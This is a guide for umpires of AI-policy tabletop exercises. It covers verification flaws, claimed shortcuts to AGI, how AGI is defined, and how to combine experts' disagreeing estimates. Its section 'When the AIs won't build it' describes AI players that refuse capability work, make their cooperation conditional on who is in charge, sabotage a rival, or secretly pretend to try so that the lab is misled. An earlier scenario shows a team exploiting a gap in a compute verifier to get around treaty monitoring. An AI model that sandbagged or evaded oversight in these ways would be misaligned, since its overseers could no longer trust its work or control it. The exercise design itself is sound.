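The umpire tells the lab's team, "The tap gave the right answer in all 40 trials at your site." The umpire tells the rival's team, "You watched a demonstration that the lab set up. Your engineers saw nothing wrong, but they haven't examined the device." The rival's players put their confidence at 75% and decline.

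The lab's government can still use the device to watch companies at home from the next round, and two allied countries, played by the white cell, agree to a trial. The rival refuses, but has written that it would accept if its own engineers could build half the devices from the same design. The lab can agree and give up a secret worth perhaps six months of its lead, or keep the secret and go without the treaty.

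If the lab hands over the design, the joint devices are ready after two more rounds, and the rival's players decide again. If it doesn't, the players will know by the debrief that the device was sound, and can then discuss whether the design was worth keeping secret.

#### Both sides trust the device, but it's flawed

The two governments agree on software for AI chips that records how much computing each chip does. An AI system wrote the software along with a Lean proof that the recorded total never falls below the true total. Mathematicians from both countries check the proof on their own machines, and it passes.

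Before the inspection, the umpire rolled to decide whether the verifier had a flaw, and the roll gave it one. The formal statement defines "computing" as the work of the chip's main processors, which leaves out a smaller unit on the same chip that can also do arithmetic useful for training. The record of computing can therefore be too low even though the proof is correct.

The umpire tells both teams: "Your mathematicians confirm that the checker accepts the proof. Your engineers found no fault in the software." Both reports are true. If a player asks what counts as computing in the proof, the technical adviser should read out the definition. A player who then asks whether anything else on the chip can do the same work has found the flaw and gets credit without a roll.

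Otherwise, each government's engineers have a 15% chance per round of noticing the flaw, which gives a 73% chance that at least one government finds it within four rounds. The umpire tells only the team whose engineers found it. That team can report the flaw, quietly fix its own chips or exploit the flaw to train a larger model than the treaty allows.

If a team uses the gap, the data centre's electricity use rises while the recorded computing stays level. If the rival pays for sensors, the umpire gives it the power readings without interpreting them. The rival must then decide whether the other side is cheating or the meter is faulty, and whether to make an accusation that could end the treaty.

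## How should a claimed shortcut to AGI be judged?

A government that reads its rival's power meters can catch a secret training run only if the run draws a lot of power. A lab's player might claim to have found a training method that needs a hundredth of the compute and will produce AGI that round. If the player is right, the meters may show nothing unusual, and the lab may have won the exercise.

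The player has made three claims: the lab has become a hundred times more efficient, its next model will do something no earlier model could, and that model will count as AGI. The umpire should rule on each claim separately, because each can be true without the others. A lab could cut its training costs a hundredfold and use the savings only to sell its existing model more cheaply. Another lab could reach AGI with ordinary methods by buying more chips. The efficiency claim is the easiest to start with, because researchers have measured how fast such gains usually come.

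### A hundredfold gain in one round

Researchers usually call this kind of progress algorithmic efficiency and measure it by how much less compute a lab needs each year to train a model of a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Then they compared large and small models within three generations of Llama, Meta's model family, to see how much capability extra compute adds when training methods stay the same. They attributed the field's remaining progress to better methods.

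Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. Two Llama generations imply gains of four- or fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. The researchers are suspicious of that last estimate but found no strong reason to leave it out.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. A researcher at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on an average with subjective weights. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

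Catch-up progress measures how few resources later developers need to reach a level somebody has already reached. A shortcut to AGI concerns a level nobody has reached, so an umpire who relies on catch-up rates will probably be too generous to the player. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests.

Two estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found progress of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

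If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a hundredfold gain takes

log 100 / log *g*

years. The table also shows what each trend would give a lab in an ordinary three-month round.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years of trend in a hundredfold gain | Ordinary gain in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5× | 5.0 | 1.3× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 4.2 | 1.3× |
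| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 2.6 | 1.6× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 | 2.0× |
| Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 50× | 1.2 | 2.7× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 | 2.8× |

In every row, the player is claiming more than a year of progress in three months. The lab would have to progress 4.5 to 20 times as fast as the trend, with a central estimate of about ten times.

AI systems that do research might supply some of that speed. In the detector project, making labour ten times faster made the whole project only 3.25 times faster. A lab that improved its methods 3.25 times as fast as the central trend would gain a factor of about 4.3 in one round. An umpire who has already granted the lab such systems can therefore offer a fourfold gain without a dice roll.

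#### What exactly got cheaper?

The lab may have improved only part of its training. Amdahl's law applies to compute as well as to time, so if a part that used half the compute now needs only a hundredth as much, training as a whole is only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some processes also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

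*AI 2027* warns that a sudden speedup in research can soon run into diminishing returns. In its example, the cost of training a model of a given capability halves every year, until AI makes research 100 times faster and the cost halves every 3.65 days. Diminishing returns then stop the process after perhaps five to ten halvings. A hundredfold cut in training cost is between six and seven halvings, so it might use up most of the savings left to find. An umpire who grants one in round two can reasonably refuse another in round three.

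The umpire can also ask whether the lab has rebuilt its current model with the new method. If the method really needs a hundredth of the compute, 50 of the lab's 5,000 chips could rebuild the model in the time all 5,000 took before. A lab that hasn't run this small test doesn't yet know whether the claimed saving is real.

Success on a small model doesn't prove that a method will work at scale. A University of Chicago team, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Their inventors could not simply scale them up from small versions. Conversely, a method that helps only very large models could fail the 50-chip test and still be valuable.

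#### How far does a hundredfold gain take the lab?

Suppose the umpire grants the whole gain and the lab spends it on a stronger model. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year. A hundred times as much compute is worth

0.168 × ln 100 ≈ 0.77 points

so the lab has jumped about 1.4 years ahead. That is slightly less than the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers another yardstick, with growth in chips and better methods together adding about tenfold a year to the field's effective compute. By that measure, a hundredfold gain is worth two years.

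Before judging the third claim, the umpire needs to know how far away the scenario's designers put AGI. The lab's remarkable result may be enough to reach AGI if the designers put it one year away, but not if they put it five years away.

### Is there a new capability?

The player's method might also let a model do something new, such as learning a job from a week's experience without retraining. As with the claim to have solved interpretability, the umpire should ask for a task that the new model can do and the lab's current one can't.

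Umpires can start with a rough base rate for changes this large. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes in the dominant approach to language models over eight years, from models that needed separate training for each task to agents that reason and use tools. Four changes in 32 quarters is a one-in-eight chance per three-month round for the whole field, or about 3% for each lab if four labs are equally likely to make the next one. This is only a starting point because the count depends on what qualifies as a change of approach.

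The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suggests how much a new approach speeds up progress. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. In their data, the pace nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, although the break came in April 2024, some months before these models appeared. An umpire who grants a new approach could double the lab's pace from the next round on. Granting several years of progress at once would go well beyond this precedent.

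### Who says it's AGI?

The September 2026 launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model shows why people should agree on a test before arguing about whether AGI has arrived. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, all solvable by humans, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On launch day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

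The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the standard harness.

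Both scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and expects a future AGI to solve the games that way. The other harness shows what Astra can do with its maker's help. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness is the fair comparison, and is still a huge improvement. On the broader index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra at first scored the same as Sol.

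ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. It noted that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. An umpire who had defined AGI as solving ARC-AGI-3 would have ruled that Astra was AGI under one harness but not under the other, and ARC Prize would have disagreed with the result.

#### Definitions that different people prefer

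The people involved didn't share a definition of AGI either. Information Age reports that OpenAI's charter describes it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that somebody has to judge which work counts as valuable. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills compared with a person. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

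Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses the sceptics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

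The term "AGI" can also have legal consequences. Fortune (2025) described a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft that would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared AGI. One party's declaration could therefore change the other's rights. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that Brockman has since said the term no longer triggers anything in a contract. An exercise has the same weakness as that clause if a team wins, or a treaty lapses, when a lab announces AGI.

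#### Fixing the test before play

The umpire doesn't have to decide what AGI really is. It's enough to write down, before the first round, what will count as AGI wherever the rules use the word:

- The definition, for example "can do the work of any of the lab's remote staff".
- The tasks, say 50 that the white cell chooses and the lab has not seen.
- The set-up, including the model's tools, memory, budget and any human help.
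- The pass mark, such as 45 tasks done as well as a typical employee would do them.
- The team or white cell member who runs the test.

The umpire shouldn't change the terms of the test after a lab has claimed to pass. If the lab completes 45 tasks with its own software and 30 without it, the agreed set-up determines which result counts. The umpire can still report both, since a government may care about the first number and a rival about the second.

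Some players will think the definition is wrong, and their characters can say so. A lab may announce AGI while a regulator denies it, and the white cell can have journalists quote both. The umpire rules only on what the system can do and whether it passed the agreed test. If no rule in the exercise depends on AGI, the umpire doesn't need a definition and can tell the players which jobs the new model can do.

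### Should the umpire allow a surprise?

Past surprises are the best reason to allow that a claimed shortcut could be real. Reasoning models arrived faster than a trend line would have suggested, and ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 for a reported training cost of under $6 million, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in a day, according to *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026). The episode shows that markets can react to a claimed shortcut before anyone has replicated it.

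AI systems also do more of the research than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also quote OpenAI as saying coding agents' share of its research compute grew a hundredfold in six months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software progress can drive further software progress, extremely dangerous capabilities may emerge very suddenly, and this wouldn't require any single great discovery.

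The historical record gives less support to a jump of this size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for a one-time change of pace at several dates between 2016 and 2020. It found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, and no strong evidence overall of a drastic speed-up. The test was too weak to rule out smaller speed-ups.

There is also little sign so far that one breakthrough would set off a chain of others. The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for a self-sustaining loop, against a recent gain of about 9%, comes from multiplying three numbers:

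- how much efficiency improves for each extra unit of research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort rises when models become more capable
- how much capability rises with efficiency, about 6.5 on the index they use

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the middle number, the gain, must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. A gain of 9% gives a product of about 0.6, which is below that threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

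AI progress ran away in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns that this figure is not a probability. The rate of efficiency progress mattered far more than any other input. Progress never ran away in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but ran away in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest. The estimates in the table disagree about the same kind of rate, although Tadepalli mainly measures the cost of running models, not of training them. An umpire who picks a row is taking a side on whether an AI takeoff is likely, and should choose it before play and note the reason.

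For a leading lab in a scenario set near the present, a reasonable compromise is to grant a fourfold gain if its AI researchers are already fast, and to give a tenfold gain a 15% chance and a hundredfold gain about 2%. These numbers are judgements, meant to keep a hundredfold gain possible but too rare for a team to plan its whole game around. Even a hundredfold gain only lets the lab train a stronger model, which then has to pass the AGI test.

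### What a shortcut does to the other teams

A more efficient training method can defeat the purpose of a treaty without anyone violating its terms. Suppose the treaty requires oversight of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁶. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, the model needs 5 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and how developers can eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The network taps from the earlier rulings would still work, but they would not cover the buildings where the training happens.

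The lab may also have to refit its deception detector to the new model, and the umpire should say so if anyone on the safety team asks.

If the umpire grants all three claims in round two, most of the other teams' plans become irrelevant. That may suit an exercise about the aftermath of AGI. The umpire can stop the clock, give every team the news its characters would have, and use the remaining time for one long closing round. An exercise about the years before AGI works better with a rule, announced at the start, that AGI can't arrive before the last round. For exercises in between, the umpire can treat the claim as still possible without letting it end the exercise.

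#### Delay

An umpire can grant the lab's gain over several rounds. If the gain multiplies by a little over four each round, it passes a hundredfold in the fourth, unless diminishing returns stop it sooner. This gives rivals time to notice and respond, and the lab has to decide each round whether to keep its researchers on the project.

#### Leak

Rivals can steal a method more easily than a model, because a good idea may be explained in one conversation. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies constantly pick up an American lab's research secrets, but stealing the trained model is a major operation because it is a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. If the lab's gain came from better training data, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks may explain most recent progress, the spies would need the data as well.

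If the lab has 5,000 chips and its rival has 1,000, a secret hundredfold gain raises the lab's advantage from five to one to 500 to one. Once the method leaks, the advantage falls back to five to one, but both sides are much closer to a dangerous model.

The rival may also suspect a breakthrough from the lab's published results. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases when nothing had changed. A rival that thought there was a 10% chance of a speed-up should raise that only to about 23% after an alarm, even if the method never misses a real one. The lab can avoid giving even this clue by keeping its new model private.

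#### A costly confirming run

The umpire can rule that the method gave promising results on a small model and require a full-size run to find out whether they hold. If the run takes 4,000 of the lab's 5,000 chips for ten weeks, the lab's other work falls eight weeks behind. Before the run, the umpire writes down the odds of each outcome, for example a 5% chance that the whole gain holds, a 30% chance that it shrinks to tenfold and a 65% chance that the method is no better than the usual one.

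This option gives the most people something to do. The lab's leaders must decide whether to risk their next product, and the government must decide whether to let the run go ahead. The rival may see that the chips are in use without knowing why. The lab could also skip the run and announce success anyway, and if investors believe it, the lab may find it hard to admit later that it never checked.

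### When the AIs won't build it

A shortcut that depends on AIs to do the research also depends on whether those AIs are willing to help. A commenter on an online forum recalled a tabletop exercise in which all the AIs were misaligned and basically refused to improve themselves rapidly, because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences that would result. Another commenter, describing an *AI 2027* game, said that the American AI stopped working on new capabilities until the labs put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

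Others in the discussion doubted that real AIs would hold back. An AI might expect a competitor's AI to go ahead anyway, or believe too readily that its own methods would keep a successor under control. An AI slightly more capable than people might even solve the control problem. These are short recollections by players and don't include the umpire's ruling.

If somebody is playing the AI, the umpire should ask that player privately, before any roll, whether the AI is really trying. If the AI openly refuses, the lab has no shortcut this round and has to negotiate with the AI. If the AI only pretends to try, the umpire tells the lab, "The confirming run showed no improvement," which is also what the lab would hear if the method didn't work. The lab can try to tell these cases apart by having its human researchers repeat one of the small experiments by hand, which takes a few weeks. If their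 version works and the AI's didn't, the lab still has a promising method, but it has to ask why the AI failed.

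## What if the technical advisers disagree?

One technical adviser may give a hundredfold gain in training efficiency a 2% chance while another, equally qualified, gives it 40%. Pete Pellegrino of the US Naval War College calls such disagreements "SME-on-SME violence" (SME is the military abbreviation for subject-matter expert). According to Burns and colleagues' summary of his talk, the fiercest disagreement is between the experts who play and the experts who rule on their moves.

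Umpires in a big naval game have little time to hear advisers argue. In a game called Global 14B, Pellegrino's staff had to turn an average of 683 orders per move into 214 pieces of feedback. Sorting the orders into sequence can take a third of the roughly two hours they have for rulings. A single umpire would then have seven seconds per order in the remaining 80 minutes, so the staff divide the work by region or type of warfare. An AI exercise produces far fewer orders, but a single one may decide the whole game.

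The players then receive a situation report and criticize it. Pellegrino says they are usually unhappy because they think the umpires don't know what they are doing. One reason is that the umpires can see every team's moves and the players can't, so a sound ruling may look absurd to the players. For example, a player who runs a safety team at a real AI company may hear that her detector failed, although she has seen the same method work. She doesn't know that a rival's spy altered her lab's test data. Another reason is that umpires and players have had different careers and expect different things. Some players decide that the game doesn't reflect reality and stop trying.

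Pellegrino says that experts follow rules they have built privately from experience. The umpire can make a disagreement more useful by drawing these rules out. One adviser's rule may be "methods that work on small models usually fail on large ones", and another's may be "labs usually solve a problem once they can measure it". Neither will state the rule unless somebody asks, so the umpire can ask each of them, "What would have to change for you to say 50%?" An adviser who answers "a successful test on a model half this size" has revealed the rule, and the others can say whether they accept it.

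### Why AI experts are further apart

Pellegrino described naval officers as decent practitioners in peacetime who have only a theory of war. AI researchers similarly know today's models well but have only theories about later ones, and they have no equivalent of the missile performance tables to bring their estimates closer together. Most claimed breakthroughs would be the first of their kind, so no adviser would have a record of judging similar claims correctly.

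Public forecasts show how far apart the advisers might be. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. He means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's next update shortened its forecasts slightly again. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have good records in forecasting generally. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

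Part of the 22-year gap comes from the definitions. To meet the institute's definition of AGI, a system has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, which is much harder than replacing programmers. Two advisers could therefore accept both forecasts without contradicting each other. An umpire who asks them only "How close are we?" will overestimate how much they disagree.

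Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an earlier survey of the institute's panel, which asked whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts put the chance at 81%, and the quarter with the lowest put it at 30%. Their forecasts also differed on how much of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs, at 50% and 10%.

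Leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the panel's median expert does. They benefit if investors believe this, but they have also seen models that outsiders haven't. They could be biased, better informed or both, and the forecast alone doesn't show which. The panel's forecast may be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

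Umpires can't easily settle the disagreement by comparing the advisers' track records. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and seldom update those they do make. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that each has different weaknesses and none is especially reliable.

### Four ways to settle a ruling

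#### The lead umpire decides

The lead umpire can listen to the advisers and pick a figure. This takes a minute and makes one person clearly responsible for the result. It works well if the umpire can tell which adviser is the better judge, but research on expert judgement suggests this is difficult.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish, and later checked the answers against monitoring data. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. Colleagues had recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the men were more overconfident. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the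 true answer 80% of the time. The men's ranges did so 61% of the time and the women's, which were slightly wider, 81%.

An umpire who favours one adviser also gains a great deal of influence over the game. Downes-Martin (2013), in the *Naval War College Review*, argues that adjudication breaks down on novel problems partly because organisers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are dominant players. In an AI exercise, an umpire who always sides with the adviser expecting rapid progress decides for the other players that AI will advance quickly.

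#### The advisers vote

Voting is quick and prevents the umpire from choosing a favourite, but it discards most of what the advisers know. Suppose three advisers each give a detector a 45% chance of working. If the umpire asks them to vote on whether it will work, all three vote no, and a claim with nearly even odds fails without a dice roll.

Votes also depend on the quality of the voters. If three advisers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly reports that majority voting and equal averaging among AI models did well when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable ones joined. An umpire who asks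 several chatbots for a second opinion should expect the same problem.

#### Private estimates, then discussion

In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see what the others said, and revise their own. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modern version. Each expert studies the question and writes a private estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The group then sees everyone's figures without names and discusses them, each expert writes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the results. Unlike the debate-style rulings at CNA, the protocol doesn't ask experts to reach a compromise. A bioengineering horizon scan used the protocol to rank emerging issues and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them (*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, 2020).

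The reef study tested this protocol. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. The researchers could score only 13 of the 14 questions because the agency that counted stranded turtles changed its methods during the study. In the second round, the median error score was 0.027 for groups and 0.035 for individuals, where zero is perfect. Six of the eight groups beat three quarters of the individuals. The average of all 58 people's answers was no more accurate than the average group of five to nine.

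Discussion seems to have helped, mostly by clearing up misunderstandings. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. One participant predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, then wrote that this was a mistake and lowered the figure to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. There was little sign of groupthink, as the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates.

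The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so simply thinking twice may account for some of the gain. It also took five weeks, and participants estimated quantities that somebody could soon measure. Predicting whether a published research finding will replicate is closer to judging a breakthrough claim. The protocol's developers say in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that it has helped groups do this accurately. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* gives umpires a useful warning that more confident people are no more accurate on average. But those predictions concerned ordinary published findings, and an unprecedented AI result may be much harder to judge.

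#### Weighting by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Each expert answers perhaps 10 to 15 questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 5% chance of falling above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would on average have one true answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

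The organiser then computes

weight = statistical accuracy × information

Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit that pattern. Experts who give narrower ranges score higher on information. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviews 49 studies with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts passed the usual statistical test of accuracy. To find out whether the differences between experts were just luck, the researchers shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If luck were the whole explanation, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Some experts are better judges than others, even if their credentials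 don't show it.

The weights also seem to help. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights with about 80% of the test questions and scored them on the rest, weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons scored Cooke's method on the same questions that had set the weights, and that they used his own formula as the yardstick. The newer comparison partly answers the first objection but still uses Cooke's formula. The weighted panels did better because their ranges were narrower, and their statistical accuracy was slightly worse. An umpire who needs one probability for a dice roll gets little benefit from narrower ranges.

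Ten questions may also be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that it would take 1,546 judgements to distinguish two experts whose calibration differs by 0.1. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the reef predictions and concluded that the weights can improve a panel's judgement but are not guaranteed to. They also point out that someone who gave the exact answer as their middle figure in nine questions out of ten would fail the accuracy test, because too many answers would fall in the same part of the range.

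For an AI exercise, the organiser could write ten questions about obscure results published in the previous month, such as how often a certain tool found planted faults, and ask each adviser for 90% ranges. A well-calibrated adviser's ranges would contain six or fewer of the ten answers only about 1% of the time, so the test can identify a badly overconfident adviser, though it can't rank two decent ones. A good score on last month's results also doesn't show that an adviser will judge an imaginary breakthrough well.

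A single dramatic event is weak evidence too. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, so if OpenAI's September 2026 proof stands, the experts who said 81% will look better than those who said 30%. But an umpire who had trusted both groups equally should then give the first group only 73% of the trust, because 81 / (81 + 30) is 0.73.

| Way to settle it | Time needed | Evidence | Main weakness |
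|---|---|---|---|
| Lead umpire decides | About a minute | Hemming and colleagues found that experience and reputation didn't identify the best judges | The umpire's own view of AI shapes the game |
| Vote | About a minute | Worked for panels of strong AI models, but not once unreliable ones joined | Turns a 45% chance into a refusal |
| Private estimates, then discussion | Ten minutes in a cut-down form; five weeks in the reef study | Groups beat most individuals on 13 reef questions | No control group, and the cut-down form is untested |
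| Weighting by tested accuracy | An hour or more before play | Cooke and colleagues found an advantage in 42 of 49 studies | Good test questions about unprecedented results don't exist |

For most exercises, private estimates followed by a short discussion are the best choice. A short test before play is worthwhile if the same advisers will rule for several days.

### Three advisers say 2%, 20% and 60%

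A lab's player claims that the detector built for the current model will work on the next one without refitting. Three advisers privately write down the chance of success as 2%, 20% and 60%.

The mean is (2 + 20 + 60) / 3, or about 27%. The median, the middle figure, is 20%. A third method averages the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The three sets of odds are 0.0204, 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is

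(0.0204 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.197

Converted back to a probability, this is 0.197 / 1.197, or about 16%.

None of the three averages is the correct one. Hemming and colleagues (2020) note that analysts rarely have evidence for choosing one average over another. The averages treat extreme figures differently, as the table shows.

| Advisers' figures | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
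| 2%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| 2%, 20%, 95% | 39% | 20% | 31% |

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 2% and 0.1%, which few people can judge in a few minutes. If one adviser says 0%, the result is 0%, whatever the others think. The mean barely changes between 2% and 0.1%, but both averages are sensitive to the highest estimate. An adviser who wants the detector to work could raise their estimate from 60% to 95%, adding 12 percentage points to the mean and 15 to the geometric mean of odds. The median doesn't change in either case, so it is a sensible default for a panel of three or more. With two advisers, the median and the mean are the same.

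#### When the formula matters

The choice of formula rarely changes the result of a single roll. With percentage dice, a roll of 17 to 27 succeeds under the mean and fails under the geometric mean of odds, so the two formulas give different results 11 times in 100. An umpire with two six-sided dice has even less to decide, because the nearest available chances are 28% and 17%.

The difference grows if the lab can try again each round. Over six rounds, a 16% chance per round gives the lab about a 66% chance of at least one success, and a 27% chance gives about 85%. The formula also matters if the exercise has a threshold, such as a rule that claims below 20% don't get a roll.

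The choice of advisers matters much more. Listening only to the third adviser instead of only to the first changes the lab's chances by 58 percentage points. If the organiser invites a fourth adviser who also says 60%, the median rises from 20% to 40%, the mean to 36% and the geometric mean of odds to 25%. Two advisers from the same research group who have read and discussed the same papers may provide little more than one opinion. The umpire should try to replace one of them or count the pair as a single adviser.

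#### Finding out what they disagree about

The umpire reads out the three figures without names and asks for the reasons behind the highest and the lowest. The adviser who said 60% took "the next model" to mean an update of the current one, and the adviser who said 2% thought it meant a new model trained from scratch with a different design. The lab's player says it is a new model with a similar design. The advisers write new figures of 5%, 20% and 35%. The mean and the median are now both 20%, and the geometric mean of odds is still 16%, so the umpire no longer needs to worry about which formula to use.

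The remaining disagreement is about a scientific question, whether separately trained models represent lying in much the same way. All three advisers give the detector a 65% chance of working if the models do and a 1% chance if they don't, so their overall estimates imply a 6%, 30% or 53% chance that the models do. The umpire can settle the question with one hidden roll at 30%, then give the detector a 65% or 1% chance depending on the result, which comes to 20% overall.

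The hidden roll also keeps later rulings consistent. If a rival lab tries to adapt a stolen copy of the detector two rounds later, the umpire already knows whether models in this world represent lying the same way. Without the roll, the umpire might rule on the two labs' attempts using contradictory assumptions about how alike models are.

### Giving the disagreement to the players

Real governments and companies also have to act while their experts disagree, so the umpire can put the advisers' dispute into the game. The lab's leaders might receive two short memos from their own staff. One recommends relying on the old detector and gives the best reasons for doing so. The other explains why the detector will probably miss the new model's lies. The leaders then choose between releasing the model on schedule and spending six weeks refitting the detector. A regulator might have heard only from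 the scientist who doubts the detector.

Making the disagreement part of the exercise works if informed people in the scenario would also disagree and a team has to make a decision that depends on the answer. In an exercise for ministers, learning to question two confident scientists may be more useful than learning whether the detector worked. The advisers can play the scientists themselves, as long as they don't know the result of the hidden roll.

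Some disputes shouldn't go to the players. If the advisers have read the claim differently, the umpire should clear that up. If they disagree about how many dice a team should roll, the players don't need to hear about it. Sharing a dispute that rests on another team's secret would reveal the secret. If a session has only half an hour left, players may spend all of it arguing about the memos.

The umpire still has to decide the game truth, even if nobody learns it until the debrief. Otherwise the umpire may be tempted to let the more eloquent team turn out to be right. At the debrief, the umpire should give all three advisers' original figures. A pooled figure of 20% might leave players thinking that experts broadly agree the method probably won't work, when one adviser had started at 60%.

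### Who shouldn't give a number

Advisers can have a stake in the game or in the real world. Some people should not estimate the chances of a particular claim:

- members of any team that would gain or lose from the ruling, and their subordinates outside the game
- anyone who helped the player write the claim
- employees of, or investors in, the real company whose method the claim is based on, or one of its direct competitors
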